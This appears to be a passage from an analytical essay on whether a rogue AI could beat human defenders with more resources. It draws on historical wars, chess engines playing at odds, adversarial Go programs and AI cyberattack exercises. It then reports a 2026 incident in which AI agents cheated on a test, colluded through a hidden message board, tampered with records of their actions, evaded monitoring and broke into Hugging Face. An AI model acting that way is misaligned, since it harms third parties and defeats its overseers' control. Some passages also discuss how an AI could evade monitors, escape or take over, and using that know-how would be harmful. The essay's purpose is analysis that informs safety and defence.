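Local allies matter even more to the comparison with AI. In the final assault on Tenochtitlan, Spaniards made up only about 1% of Cortés's army, which was roughly as large as the Aztec force of 80,000 to 300,000 warriors. Cortés had used a moderate advantage to recruit people who already resented Aztec rule, which brought the resource ratio down to somewhere near 1. He then won a fairly even battle, rather than overcoming odds of several hundred to one by fighting better. Robert Clive similarly won the battle of Plassey for the East India Company in Bengal in 1757 by getting the commander of the opposing army to change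 sides.

A rogue AI would find this hard to repeat because it would have few allies it could trust, but it might not have to recruit anyone openly. AI Impacts' essay describes a hypothetical war between people who rely on AI advisers and people who don't. The first group wins, but by the end the advisers hold the real power and use the humans who obey them to suppress those who refuse.

The Spanish lead may also have been more than modest. Steel armour, gunpowder and horses were all new to the Aztecs and Incas, and small groups of cavalry could rout thousands of foot soldiers who had never faced a charge. If that lead was enormous, we can learn little from these cases about small ones. Kokotajlo's claim is safest for Afonso, whose enemies also had guns, but Afonso conquered the least.

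### Wars in which one side was much larger

Three victories can't show how often weaker sides lose. In *How the Weak Win Wars*, Arreguín-Toft (2001) counted both the wins and the losses of weaker sides in about 170 wars between 1800 and 1998. He multiplied each side's population by the size of its armed forces, then halved the stronger side's figure because strong states usually have commitments elsewhere. He included wars in which the halved figure was still at least five times the weaker side's.

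This threshold is lower than it sounds, because a country with 3.2 times the people and 3.2 times the soldiers would pass it. In the Vietnam War, the United States had about ten times North Vietnam's population and armed forces. Multiplying the two advantages and halving the result gives a ratio of 49 to 1. Very few of these conflicts can have been as lopsided as one between a rogue AI and the owners of most of the world's computers.

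The weaker side won nearly 30% of the wars, and won more often over time. But Arreguín-Toft counted stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the stronger side, so in some of these "wins" the weaker side only survived.

He explains the upsets by strategy. A direct strategy is meant to destroy the enemy's armed forces, and an indirect one is meant to destroy the enemy's will to fight. The weaker side's indirect strategy is guerrilla warfare, and the stronger side's is what he calls barbarism, the systematic violation of the laws of war, mostly by attacking civilians. When both sides used the same approach, the stronger side won 76% of the time. When one was direct and the other indirect, the weaker side won 63% of the time. Wars with opposite approaches lasted 4.9 years on average, compared with 2.7 years for wars with the same approach. He thinks the delay defeats strong countries because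 their leaders have promised the public a quick victory.

The difference is large, but the mismatched wars were rare. His percentages imply only 22 of them, of which the weaker side won about 14. The weaker side also won about 35 wars in which both sides used the same approach, although his theory predicts that it would lose those. Mismatched strategies therefore account for only a minority of the upsets.

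*Arreguín-Toft, Ivan. How the Weak Win Wars* (Souva, 2007), a review of the later book, adds that countries don't choose strategies at random. Geography, technology, the type of government and the leader all influence the choice, and each might also affect who wins. For example, people with mountains to hide in are more likely to try guerrilla warfare, but they might have been harder to conquer whatever strategy they chose. Souva also thinks the book doesn't properly test whether democracies fare worse, since that would require comparing the governments on both sides.

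### Whether breaking the rules helped

Arreguín-Toft recorded barbarism only for the stronger side, so his data can't show whether a weaker side gains by ignoring the rules. They are more useful for judging what the stronger side, here the lawful defenders, loses by showing restraint.

Guerrillas depend on their enemy's restraint, because they leave their farms and families within its reach and need civilians to feed and inform them. In 1900, after the British captured the first Boer capital in South Africa, the Boer commanders were closely divided about whether to surrender. Their faith in British decency tipped them towards a guerrilla war. The British won after putting civilians into camps, where as many as 28,000 Boer women and children died.

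Arreguín-Toft concludes that brutality can defeat guerrillas militarily but backfires on a country that wants lasting political control. France used torture to win the Battle of Algiers in 1957. When the public found out, opposition grew in France and resistance grew in Algeria, which France gave up a few years later.

Arreguín-Toft's figures are less useful here than his examples. As Souva points out, the published results combine the different strategies, so readers can't see how often barbarism or guerrilla warfare succeeded. His definition of barbarism is also a little circular. He included bombing campaigns that continued after damage assessments had cast serious doubt on whether they worked, so the category contains some failures by design.

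Restraint doesn't always prevent success. In Vietnam, small units of US Marines worked alongside local villagers to secure one village at a time. They were militarily effective and followed the laws of war, but they needed years, and the delay helped their opponents. If restraint harms a side mostly by slowing it down, it would do more harm against an AI that can act within hours.

The best-known evidence on rule-breaking by the weaker side comes from terrorism. *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (Abrahms, 2006) examined all 28 groups that the US State Department had listed as foreign terrorist organisations since 2001. The groups achieved three of their 42 stated policy aims, or 7%. Counting limited successes raises this to 17%. By comparison, one leading study found that economic sanctions, which few people consider very effective, work 34% of the time.

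Two groups achieved the three successes. Hezbollah drove international peacekeepers out of southern Lebanon in 1984 and Israeli forces in 2000, and the Tamil Tigers gained control of parts of Sri Lanka from 1990. Both groups attacked military and diplomatic targets more often than civilians. Groups that mainly attacked civilians achieved none of their aims. The type of demand mattered too. Groups succeeded in three of eight attempts to gain territory or expel a foreign army, but in none of 22 attempts to destroy a society or change its political system.

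Abrahms explains this with the psychological finding that people tend to infer the intention behind an action from its effects. A country whose citizens are being killed concludes that the killers want to destroy it, whatever they have demanded, so it sees no point in making concessions.

Abrahms scored the groups generously in some ways, for example by crediting terrorism with every success even if a peace process had contributed. But the list includes only groups still active after 2001, so it leaves out any that had won and disbanded earlier. It's also possible that groups attack civilians because they are too weak to fight soldiers, and that weakness could explain the failures. *The effectiveness of terrorism*, a later overview, reports that Abrahms returned to the question in 2012, accounted for each side's fighting capacity and the scale of the group's aims, and still found that attacking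 civilians made concessions less likely.

The political scientist Peter Krause argued in 2013 that scholars disagree about terrorism's effectiveness largely because they choose different cases and methods. In a response published by the scholarly network H-Diplo, Abrahms says that Krause mischaracterises the research and that empirical studies find terrorists almost never get what they demand from governments. Even if Abrahms is right, the result covers only attempts to make a government change its policy. It would suggest that a rogue AI is likely to fail if it tries to extort obedience by killing people, but not if it steals computing power, since theft doesn't require anyone to concede.

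The conquistadors also broke rules, and it helped them a great deal. Pizarro won his first and most important victory by lying about coming in peace. The Spanish in Mexico later broke their treaties with the allies who had won the war for them. Deception works before the victim understands what is happening, whereas terrorism is obvious at once and gives the victim a reason to fight back. A rogue AI would probably gain most from breaking rules while it was still hidden.

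### What carries over to AI

Human conquerors almost always want a habitable country with people who work and pay taxes. That is why France could win a war in Algeria through brutality and still lose the country. An AI with no use for people could accept damage that no human conqueror would want. But while it still needs people to run power stations and chip factories, it is in much the same position as an occupying army, and terrorising those people could deprive it of what it needs. This constraint would disappear once the AI could maintain its own infrastructure.

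A rogue AI could also put a copy of itself on each suitable machine it captured, whereas Cortés needed persuasion and local grievances to turn a captured region into an army. But the owners of a captured server can unplug it, while the Aztecs had no comparable way to stop Cortés's allies.

Guerrillas need a sanctuary and a supportive population. An escaped AI would need a sanctuary too, such as computers that nobody monitors, but it could manage without popular support.

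The political scientist Andrew Mack argued that big countries lose small wars because they have less at stake than their opponents and can withdraw. Defenders who understood that a rogue AI threatened everyone would have nowhere to withdraw to, so they should be much harder to wear down. This protection would be weaker early on, when many officials might still consider the AI a nuisance.

The biggest difference between these past wars and a conflict with a rogue AI is in general intelligence. The Spanish, Aztecs, British and Boers differed in equipment, experience and organisation, but as peoples they were about equally intelligent. Their wars are therefore some evidence about small capability gaps but almost none about a gap of 100, where the rules might decide the outcome. Some people think conflicts between species are a better guide to large gaps. Human hunters nearly wiped out the far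 stronger American buffalo, while rats have survived centuries of extermination because they hide well, breed quickly and live on very little. But neither animal had a defender as intelligent as its attackers, whereas people facing a rogue AI might have a defender as intelligent as the AI.

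## Experiments that set skill against resources

Experimenters can rerun a game or a simulated computer attack with different skill or resources, which they can't do with a war. They can take a piece away from the stronger player, or give the defenders a worse AI, and see how much the results change.

### Measuring skill with Elo ratings

Chess players measure skill with Elo ratings, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised. Players gain points when they do better than their ratings predict and lose points when they do worse. If one player's rating is D points higher than another's, that player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

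1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Equal players should therefore score 50% each. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 76%, 400 gives about 91%, and 800 gives 99%. This is Tullock's simplest contest function again, with strength growing tenfold for every 400 rating points, so each 400 points of lead multiplies the odds by ten.

When one player is much stronger than another, their results are a poor measure of the gap in their ratings. Chess engines win almost every game against humans when both sides start with all their pieces, and a perfect score is consistent with a lead of 1,000 rating points or of 2,000. Handicaps avoid this problem. If the engine gives up pieces until it starts to lose some games, the missing pieces show how much material its extra skill is worth.

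### What a chess engine can give away

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess engine. Some of its contributors have adapted it to play "odds" games, which it starts without one or more of its pieces.

At first, the chess engine Leela Chess Zero wasn't strong enough to beat a top player when it started without a knight. The grandmaster David Navara won their March 2024 match by six games to two, with two draws, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). The engine was then using an ordinary network, with a setting that made it treat its opponent as weaker. The developers later trained a network specially for knight odds. This version beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman by 14 games to two in an unofficial match, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024). Another engine, Komodo Dragon, had won only three of its 21 games in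 earlier knight-odds matches against grandmasters.

Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players of fast chess, then lost to Leela at both knight and rook odds. Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura had expected the larger handicap to matter more. The table gives the main results. Times are the minutes the human had for the game, plus the seconds added after each move.

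| Leela's handicap | Opponent | Human's time | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | David Navara | Mostly 3 min + 2 s | 2 wins, 2 draws, 6 losses |
| Knight | Aleksandr Lenderman | 15 min + 10 s | 14 wins, 2 draws, 2 losses |
| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura | Blitz (a few minutes) | Won 14–2 |
| Knight | Joel Benjamin | 60 min + 30 s | Lost the match |
| Rook | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 min + 2 s | 7 wins, 5 draws, 2 losses |
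| Rook | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | Mostly 3 min + 2 s | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| Rook | 17 players in Jerusalem | 90 min + 30 s | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| Queen, in return for a knight | Jeffery Xiong | 3 min + 1 s | Lost 14–20 |
| Queen | Hikaru Nakamura | Bullet (even faster) | Drew the match |

A queen is about the largest handicap Leela's skill can overcome, and only in very fast games. In early 2026 Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the odds programs on home computers, offered $300 to the first strong titled player who could outscore Leela over 30 games. Leela started without its queen and the human started without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that grandmasters and players just below that level played more than 400 games at three minutes plus one second a move. Only Xiong, one of the best blitz players in the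 world, had a winning score. The runner-up scored 25–32, and most of the others were below 30%.

In slow games Leela can overcome only a much smaller handicap. Grandmaster Joel Benjamin won their 2025 match, in which Leela played each game a knight down. According to *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, a forum discussion, Leela scored evenly without its king's knight but struggled without its queen's knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) estimates that in slow games Leela is level with a strong grandmaster (rated about 2600) at knight odds and with an international master (about 2400) at rook odds.

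Thinking time made a bigger difference than the step from a knight to a rook. At rook odds, Leela performed like a player rated 2909 in blitz but like one rated 2321, nearly 600 points lower, in the slow games in Jerusalem. These figures are rough, because most of the Jerusalem players were young and probably better than their ratings, and Leela was playing up to 12 of them at once on one graphics card. Still, the pattern is bad for defenders who need approval before they act, because an attack that leaves them minutes to decide takes away the thinking time that helped the humans most.

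The humans who won did so by simplifying the position. A player who is a rook ahead can trade pieces evenly until the rook is nearly all that remains, so a small lead matters more as the board empties. Leela played for complicated positions, and the humans eventually overlooked something. In slow rook-odds games, no human won with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by the chess site Lichess, and some lost with 90 to 92%. Defenders may have a similar choice. They can use their control over the machines to cut the power to a suspect server, or they can fight a long contest inside the network, which favours whoever is cleverer.

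Leela also had a lot of practice at playing at a disadvantage. By December 2025 the odds programs had played more than a million games, and their operators had kept adjusting them. A rogue AI couldn't practise this way against its real opponents, since one failed attempt might expose it. It could practise in simulations, but they would only be as accurate as its knowledge of the defences.

The chess handicaps are tiny compared with a rogue AI's. By the usual count, in which a pawn is worth 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, a full set of pieces is worth 39. The opponent therefore has 1.3 times the engine's material when the engine starts without its queen, and less than 1.1 times when it starts without a knight. Small leads in material are unusually valuable in chess, so we can't infer that a much more capable AI would have no hope against an opponent with 1,000 times its resources.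 But the results do count against the idea that enough skill makes resources irrelevant, because an engine far stronger than any human still can't reliably beat a grandmaster in slow games when it starts without a knight.

### Weak programs that beat superhuman ones

A single rating can also hide a serious weakness. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes a program that Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained in 2022 solely to beat KataGo, which plays the board game Go far better than any human. They used at most 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo. The program was bad enough at Go that an amateur could beat it. It won by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones, because KataGo doesn't detect when such a ring is about to be captured. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the trick and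 beat KataGo in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

Elo ratings can't represent this result. KataGo beats every human who plays normally, amateurs beat the attacking program, and the attacking program beats KataGo.

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions of this kind to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng, Pelrine and colleagues tested three defences: this one, repeated training against new attackers, and a different type of network. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with new versions of the same trick.

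The researchers found the weakness by having their program play against KataGo again and again, and the same method could help either side in a conflict with a rogue AI. If a model escapes, its developer would normally still have the original and could search it for blind spots. But a rogue AI could do the same to defenders who relied on an open-weight model, since it could download a copy and practise against it in private. The developer's advantage would fade if the escaped AI retrained itself, although the Go results suggest that retraining often leaves the old weakness partly in place.

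### AI agents attacking and defending computers

*Cybersecurity AI* describes 23 contests in which both sides had equal skill, because Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 ran every agent. In each contest, two teams received identical machines with security flaws. Each team had one agent to defend its own machine and another to attack the opponent's. The defenders had full administrative access, the attackers had only a network address, and all of them had 15 minutes.

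That makes 46 team runs. The defending agents patched at least one flaw in 25 of them (54.3%), and the attacking agents gained access in 13 (28.3%). A difference this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time if the true rates were equal. But the machine's services stayed fully available in only 11 of the 25 runs with a patch. Counting only those 11 as successes lowers the defenders' rate to 23.9%, slightly but not significantly below the attackers' rate. The researchers' strictest test also required that nobody had broken in, and only seven runs (15.2%) met all three conditions.

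The 15.2% figure understates how well the defence did, because a machine that nobody entered still counts as a failure if its defender patched nothing or interrupted a service. Defenders kept attackers out of 33 of the 46 machines (72%). The short time limit probably helped them, since attackers often ran out of time after the first step. The study is also too small to show that attack and defence were equal. Once services had to stay up, the data were consistent with anything from a 14-point lead for the defenders to a 22-point lead for the attackers.

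In the study, the duty to keep services running cut the number of successful defences from 25 to 11, which would be a restraint factor of 0.44 for this one task. Much of that loss occurred because the agents often changed settings unrelated to the flaw and broke something else. A more skilled defender would lose fewer defences to the same rule, so improving the defenders' AI may raise their restraint factor as well as their strength.

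*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) pitted models against each other on ten machines, for 20 minutes each. The research team's own model, alias1, won two, tied four and lost four against OpenAI's GPT-5. Against Claude Sonnet 4, it won three, tied five and lost two. These models were too close in ability for so few matches to separate them. Another test used only two easy machines but let each model run in its own agent software. Alias1 took an average of 69.6% of the points in that test, although it had solved fewer problems than its opponent Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a standard hacking test. Good agent software may therefore make up for some of the difference between models, but the team had built both the contest and the winning software.

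### Stronger attackers against weaker defenders

Two studies from 2026 come closer to testing a capability gap. Both used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the attacker. The defender was either the same model or alias2-mini, a much smaller model that an organisation can run on its own machines.

Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, first let the attacker work unopposed on a simulated company network. In its best session, it took control of 11 of the 13 machines it found, in a little over four hours. Against an equal defender, it took control of six machines and needed 12 hours. When the smaller model defended the network, the attacker again took control of 11 machines, in under five hours.

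The smaller model was less skilled but had other advantages, including a 30-minute head start, a map of the network, administrators' passwords and 66 agents working in parallel. It noticed the attacker in about 20 minutes, while the stronger defender took two hours. But most of its agents worked on the wrong things, and one locked the whole team out of the computer it was working from. This is a reason for caution about the argument from numbers, since a smaller number of better agents might have achieved more. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the smaller model because the researchers wrote the instructions for Opus 4.6 and didn't adapt them.

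They ran each of these contests only once. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with the attacker imitating five different hacking groups. On the company network, the defender equal to the attacker lost 2 to 8 machines, 4.6 on average. The weaker defender lost 6 to 12, 9.8 on average, and did worse against all five versions of the attacker.

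On a second network, modelled on a healthcare provider and a government agency, the gap hardly mattered. The attacker took over no machines in nine of the ten runs, whichever model was defending. In the tenth, it took over two after the defender's session had ended. Firewalls separate the sections of this network, and the attackers got stuck at the edge. In the earlier study, the attacker got nowhere even though the smaller model had put some of its firewall rules on the wrong computer.

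Balassone and colleagues conclude that network layout alone determined who won, but that is true only if losing two machines counts the same as losing 12. A better reading is that a good layout can make up for a weak defender, and that the defender's ability matters a lot without a good layout. This fits the earlier point that defences which remove opportunities need less skill than those which must recognise an attack.

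The time limits probably made the defenders on the second network look more effective than they were. In the earlier study, the attacker faced no defender and needed about 48 hours over several sessions to capture the whole network, while the runs with a defender lasted about five to seven hours. But the unopposed attacker took three machines in its first four hours, so the time limits alone don't explain how well the defenders did.

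Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also found that attack needed much more skill than defence on simpler networks. In one set of tests, the attacker had to capture "flags", pieces of data on the target machines. The smaller model captured none of 164 flags, while Opus 4.6 captured 67. But the smaller model defended as well as Opus 4.6. Either model could stop the attacker from capturing any flags on networks of six and 30 machines if it protected every machine. Guarding only one machine in the larger network made almost no difference, because the attacker went round it.

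Both models defended the 30-machine network by making every server unreachable, so this result isn't strong evidence that defenders can be less capable than attackers. A hospital, for example, can't keep its patient records unreachable for long. The researchers didn't require the defenders to keep anything running, and that requirement is what removed the defenders' lead in the 2025 contests.

*PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) tested AI defenders under strict rules. The AI could request only actions on an approved list, and software rejected any request that was not in the right format. The AI contained a staged attack on a small company network in 13 of 18 trials. In four of the five failures the software rejected the AI's report, and in the fifth the AI decided that no action was needed. The rules therefore accounted for most of the failures, though the formatting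 errors should be easy to fix. Without such rules, a mistaken AI might have shut down something important.

Supervising a stronger model seems harder than keeping it out of a network. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues estimated that an overseer 400 Elo points weaker than the model it oversees succeeds about 52% of the time in a debate game but only 9 to 14% in three other games. The estimated success rate falls further as the overseen model gets stronger.

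### What games with fixed rules leave out

In all these contests, the organisers decided what resources each side had. An attacker that captured a machine could use it to reach others, but couldn't sell what was on it and rent a hundred more. A rogue AI short of resources would mainly try to acquire more, so these contests leave out its best strategy. Defenders couldn't call the police or ask a cloud company to close an account, and except in *PocketAgents*, they seldom needed permission to act.

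The attackers also had little reason to hide. The defenders knew an attack was coming, and attackers could usually keep trying after they were noticed. Some agents made more than 50,000 password guesses. Balassone and colleagues saw none of the usual methods of disguising traffic or erasing traces, although in eight of the ten runs on the company network the attacker did take over one of the defender's own security tools. These exercises therefore can't be used to estimate the hiding factor, but the takeovers support Buterin's worry about an AI capturing a central defence.

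Even the boundaries of the exercises held only because people enforced them. When defenders blocked their way, some attacking agents attacked the system running the exercise and the defender's own computer, until Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues told them not to. In a test without a defender, an agent looked up published solutions, and the researchers discarded the run. For a rogue AI, going outside such boundaries might be the easiest way to win.

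None of these studies combined a large capability gap with a large difference in resources. The chess engine was far more skilled than its opponents but gave up at most a queen. In the network exercises, the defenders had better information and a head start, but far less than 1,000 times the attacker's computing power. Experimenters could test much more of this range by giving a weaker model 10, 100 and then 1,000 times the computing power of a stronger one. The results would help estimate the exponent b in the break-even formula.

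## Assessments inside AI companies and real incidents

Agents inside AI companies already have real permissions on real machines, and no organiser decides what each side may use. Until 2026, outsiders knew little about what those agents could do without being caught or stopped. Then METR assessed agents at four leading companies. Less than two months after it published the results, agents at one of the four broke into another company.

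### METR's assessment of four companies

METR's Frontier Risk Report covers agents that worked inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March 2026. According to METR, each company gave it access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and to private information about how staff used and monitored agents. METR then assessed the agents' means (which harmful actions they could carry out), motive (whether they would try) and opportunity (whether an attempt would get past the safeguards).

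The motive it found is the mundane one of finishing a task. Companies train agents to complete tasks, and agents often cheat when a task is too hard. Wiblin reports that when METR made one programming task hard enough, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts. In another case, Opus 4.6 had instructions to use an older model, but the account for that model had run out of credit, so Opus searched the internet for a free model and used that instead. An agent that runs short of computing power has a similar reason to take some without asking. METR wrote in its *Progress Report* (2026) that it knew of no agent that had, outside artificial scenarios, taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

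Agents had the opportunity because they usually inherited the permissions of the employee they worked for. They could also start cloud jobs, some of which escaped monitoring. David Rein, a METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic imitating an evil Claude, found that an agent could probably set up enough unmonitored computing capacity to run about one copy of a frontier model. He also disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors didn't have access to his notes, and METR thinks they would have caught him almost immediately if they had been able to read them. The best models still needed to reason in writing to do hard tasks, so an AI in Rein's position would have had to write out its plans where the monitors could read them.

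Agents were weakest on means. They could finish software projects that take experts days or weeks if progress was easy to check, but they were poor at strategy. Rein listed 16 effective and 16 ineffective ways of getting round Anthropic's monitoring, and the company's best internal models did little better than chance at telling them apart. Some agents disguised suspicious text in a form that the monitoring models could read just as easily. An escaped AI might also have to earn money to pay for its own servers. In a test of making money, Claude Opus 4.7 had four days, internet access and $5,000 to make as much as possible, and it made nothing in any of its four runs.

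The findings depend on how hard the company is looking.

| What a rogue deployment would face | Finding for early 2026 |
|---|---|
| Casual oversight by the agent's user | Agents could plausibly start a small deployment and hide it |
| Routine monitoring | Rein expected Anthropic to catch a rogue agent within days, or weeks at most |
| An active investigation by the company | Agents couldn't hide a deployment of significant size |
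| A high-priority effort to shut it down | Agents couldn't make a deployment survive |

Rein expected Anthropic to catch the agent even though the company's monitoring would probably miss any particular action. An agent has to take many actions to achieve anything, and each one adds to the risk of detection. If each action has a 1% chance of raising an alarm, an agent has only a 37% chance of getting through 100 of them unnoticed. An alarm starts an investigation, in which the agent's transcripts, billing records and network logs all have to be consistent with one another.

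The terms of the exercise favoured the companies. Each could withdraw unannounced until it had approved the use of its private information, so readers can't know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. Each could also remove or anonymise its own non-public information, and METR flagged a removal only if it considered the removed information highly relevant to its conclusions. METR left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, partly because it needs good relations with the companies. But the companies had no right to approve the report itself, and METR stands by its conclusions. The finding that small rogue deployments were possible is probably more reliable than the finding that they would be fragile, because the companies had reason to dislike the first, while the second depends more on what they told METR about their own defences.

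In May, METR forecast that rogue deployments would become substantially more robust in the following months. By then, agents at OpenAI had already begun doing something that neither METR's report nor OpenAI's managers had taken into account.

### How the message board began

OpenAI trains and tests many of its agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. In 2026, the agents could install software from a shared package server even when they had no internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report describe how the agents came to use this server for other purposes.

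On 8 May, an agent in training needed files from the internet to fill in a spreadsheet, but it couldn't reach the internet. It tried and failed to get them through the package server, and accidentally left a file behind. Four days later, another agent needed a missing file and left a note on the server asking other agents for it. By 13 May, more agents had found such notes and were adding their own. On 26 May, agents got onto the internet through the server, partly by using information from the notes. An internal team noticed some of this around then, but the leaders who dealt with later alerts didn't grasp its significance.

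Agents gained administrator control of the server on 26 June, and a security tool raised an alarm the next day. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the server as a message board. According to OpenAI, the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 4 July, the agents made so many requests that the server crashed. OpenAI then took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, and rebuilt the server, which erased the message board. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, and the agents had a new message board a day later.

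Training had probably encouraged this behaviour. OpenAI trains some agents to work together through an official tool, and it believes they generalised the habit to settings without the tool. Serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, became more common over the course of one training run that contributed to the main model in the attack. Some agents broke out of their tasks' boundaries and got the right answer, which the training process rewarded.

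### The attack on Hugging Face

ExploitGym has 898 tasks. In each, an agent must break into a piece of software through one particular flaw and capture a flag hidden inside. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and some of those are probably impossible. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the new message board, 93% were among these 198. An agent that couldn't solve its task looked for a way to cheat, tried the package server because it was one of the few things it could reach, and found the other agents there.

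Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, so they set out to deceive it. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check. The agents could have submitted the calculated flags on the first day, and the attack that followed did not improve their scores.

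The best outside account comes from two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who spent six days at OpenAI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

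The agents organised themselves quickly. One became a coordinator and sent out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and the agents that received them often passed parts of the work on to others. Some agents agreed to run experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing, because the results might help the group. Others looked for volunteers and pressed agents that had little time left. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that one agent of the same ability probably couldn't have reached alone, even with much more time.

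They turned to Hugging Face hoping to find records of other ExploitGym runs, which might show how the scorer worked. On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials left exposed on the internet and shared them on the board. On 11 July, agents used flaws in the way Hugging Face processed uploaded datasets to run commands on its servers. In less than 13 hours, they went from controlling one small part of the system to having administrator-level access in several places. They eventually ran commands on 41 production servers and copied four private code repositories and a limited amount of other private data.

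Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents, that most of these failed, and that every destructive request to the cloud systems used a mode that only simulates the result. But failed attempts did little to set the agents back, and other agents could immediately try something else.

A large share of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, including those of every central coordinator that Wijk and colleagues had identified. The researchers don't know why. Activity on the board dropped, partly because the attack had produced nothing useful about the scorer. Hugging Face cut off the remaining access on 13 July.

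### How the four limits held

The agents hardly tried to hide from people. At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' dataset expressed interest in tampering with the records of their actions, and about 7% succeeded in making a record differ from what had happened. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious trials, though they couldn't rule out subtler ones. In every case they saw, the agents said they were trying to fool the scorer. The agents didn't alter their written reasoning, even though they openly described there what they were doing.

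This openness had no consequences for the agents for 11 days, because OpenAI wasn't running its reasoning monitors on these tests. When the company later ran its current monitors on the transcripts, it found that they would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. The agents could use nearly all of their strength without being stopped, so their hiding factor was close to 1, even though they used almost no skill at hiding. The hiding factor therefore depends on how closely defenders watch, as well as on the capability gap.

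The agents did not need to earn or steal money either. OpenAI supplied the computing power for tens of thousands of them and gave some far larger reasoning budgets than its products allow. The message board let them pool what they had across separate tests. Outside OpenAI, they used an application that a customer was running on the cloud platform Modal and a stranger's account on a storage service. This supports the earlier point that an AI inside its developer does not start short of resources. It is weak evidence that an escaped AI could acquire them, and Sourbut, writing three months after the attack, still classed full escape as hypothetical.

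The shortage of allies was the limit on a rogue AI that held up least well. Of 533 agents active on the board when the attack on Hugging Face began, more than 90% quickly joined it. They had similar tasks, nearly all ran on the same model, and training had generally inclined them to help their peers. They didn't need the elaborate proofs of trustworthiness that theorists have proposed for cooperation between AIs. One agent held back because it thought the attack was unauthorised. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as permission.

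Other agents read the board, called the activity "clearly unethical" and left, and a few took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data. Agents also ignored one another's requests and blocked one another's work. Their readiness to trust strangers might also have helped a defender. An agent that accepts an order from an unknown account on a message board would probably also accept one from a security engineer pretending to be an agent, so an overseer who understood the board in time could have posted an order to stop.

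The agents' dependence on other people's infrastructure did the most to end the attack. They couldn't keep themselves running, so their campaign shrank when their runs ended, and it stopped when Hugging Face shut them out. But even this limit took effect slowly. Wiping the package server on 5 July set the agents back by only about three days. After OpenAI decided to shut down the whole family of research models, it reported on 23 July that all work involving them had stopped. On 29 July, it found another version still running with little traffic. There is no sign that this version was hiding, and a deployment that was trying to survive might have lasted longer.

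### How the defenders responded

Hugging Face used language models to pick out real warnings in its security logs, and these models raised the first alarm. Its staff then had to reconstruct what the attackers had done from more than 17,000 recorded events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), commercial models' safety filters blocked these records, so the staff switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and running the model locally kept stolen passwords and other sensitive data inside the company.

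Hugging Face calls this an "asymmetry problem" because the attackers followed no usage policy, while a usage policy kept the defenders from using the best available models. The same kind of filter hindered Wijk and colleagues in OpenAI's offices until OpenAI gave them a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without it. So the filter seriously hinders a company that first encounters it during an attack, but a provider can quickly remove it for someone it knows. Hugging Face recommends having a capable open-weight model vetted and ready before an incident.

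It's encouraging that GLM 5.2, a second-choice model, could work out what happened in an attack that mostly came from a stronger, unreleased model, even though open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months. But reading a log afterwards is much easier than deciding what to do next, and these attackers hadn't tried hard to mislead human investigators. The result therefore suggests that defenders can tolerate a modest capability gap when analysing logs after an attack, but it is little evidence about whether they could stop one in progress.

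The investigators had less reason to trust their AI than Hugging Face did, because the model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the attack. Many of the 1,300 or so transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so Wijk and colleagues had agents running the model read them, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that people missed for some time. In one case, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code under an innocent description, and the analysis agent's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues found no evidence that their AI had lied to them, but they weren't confident they would have noticed. Demski raised a more severe version of this problem when commenting on Kokotajlo and colleagues' *AI 2027* scenario, warning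 that defenders may not be able to count on their own AI to take their side.

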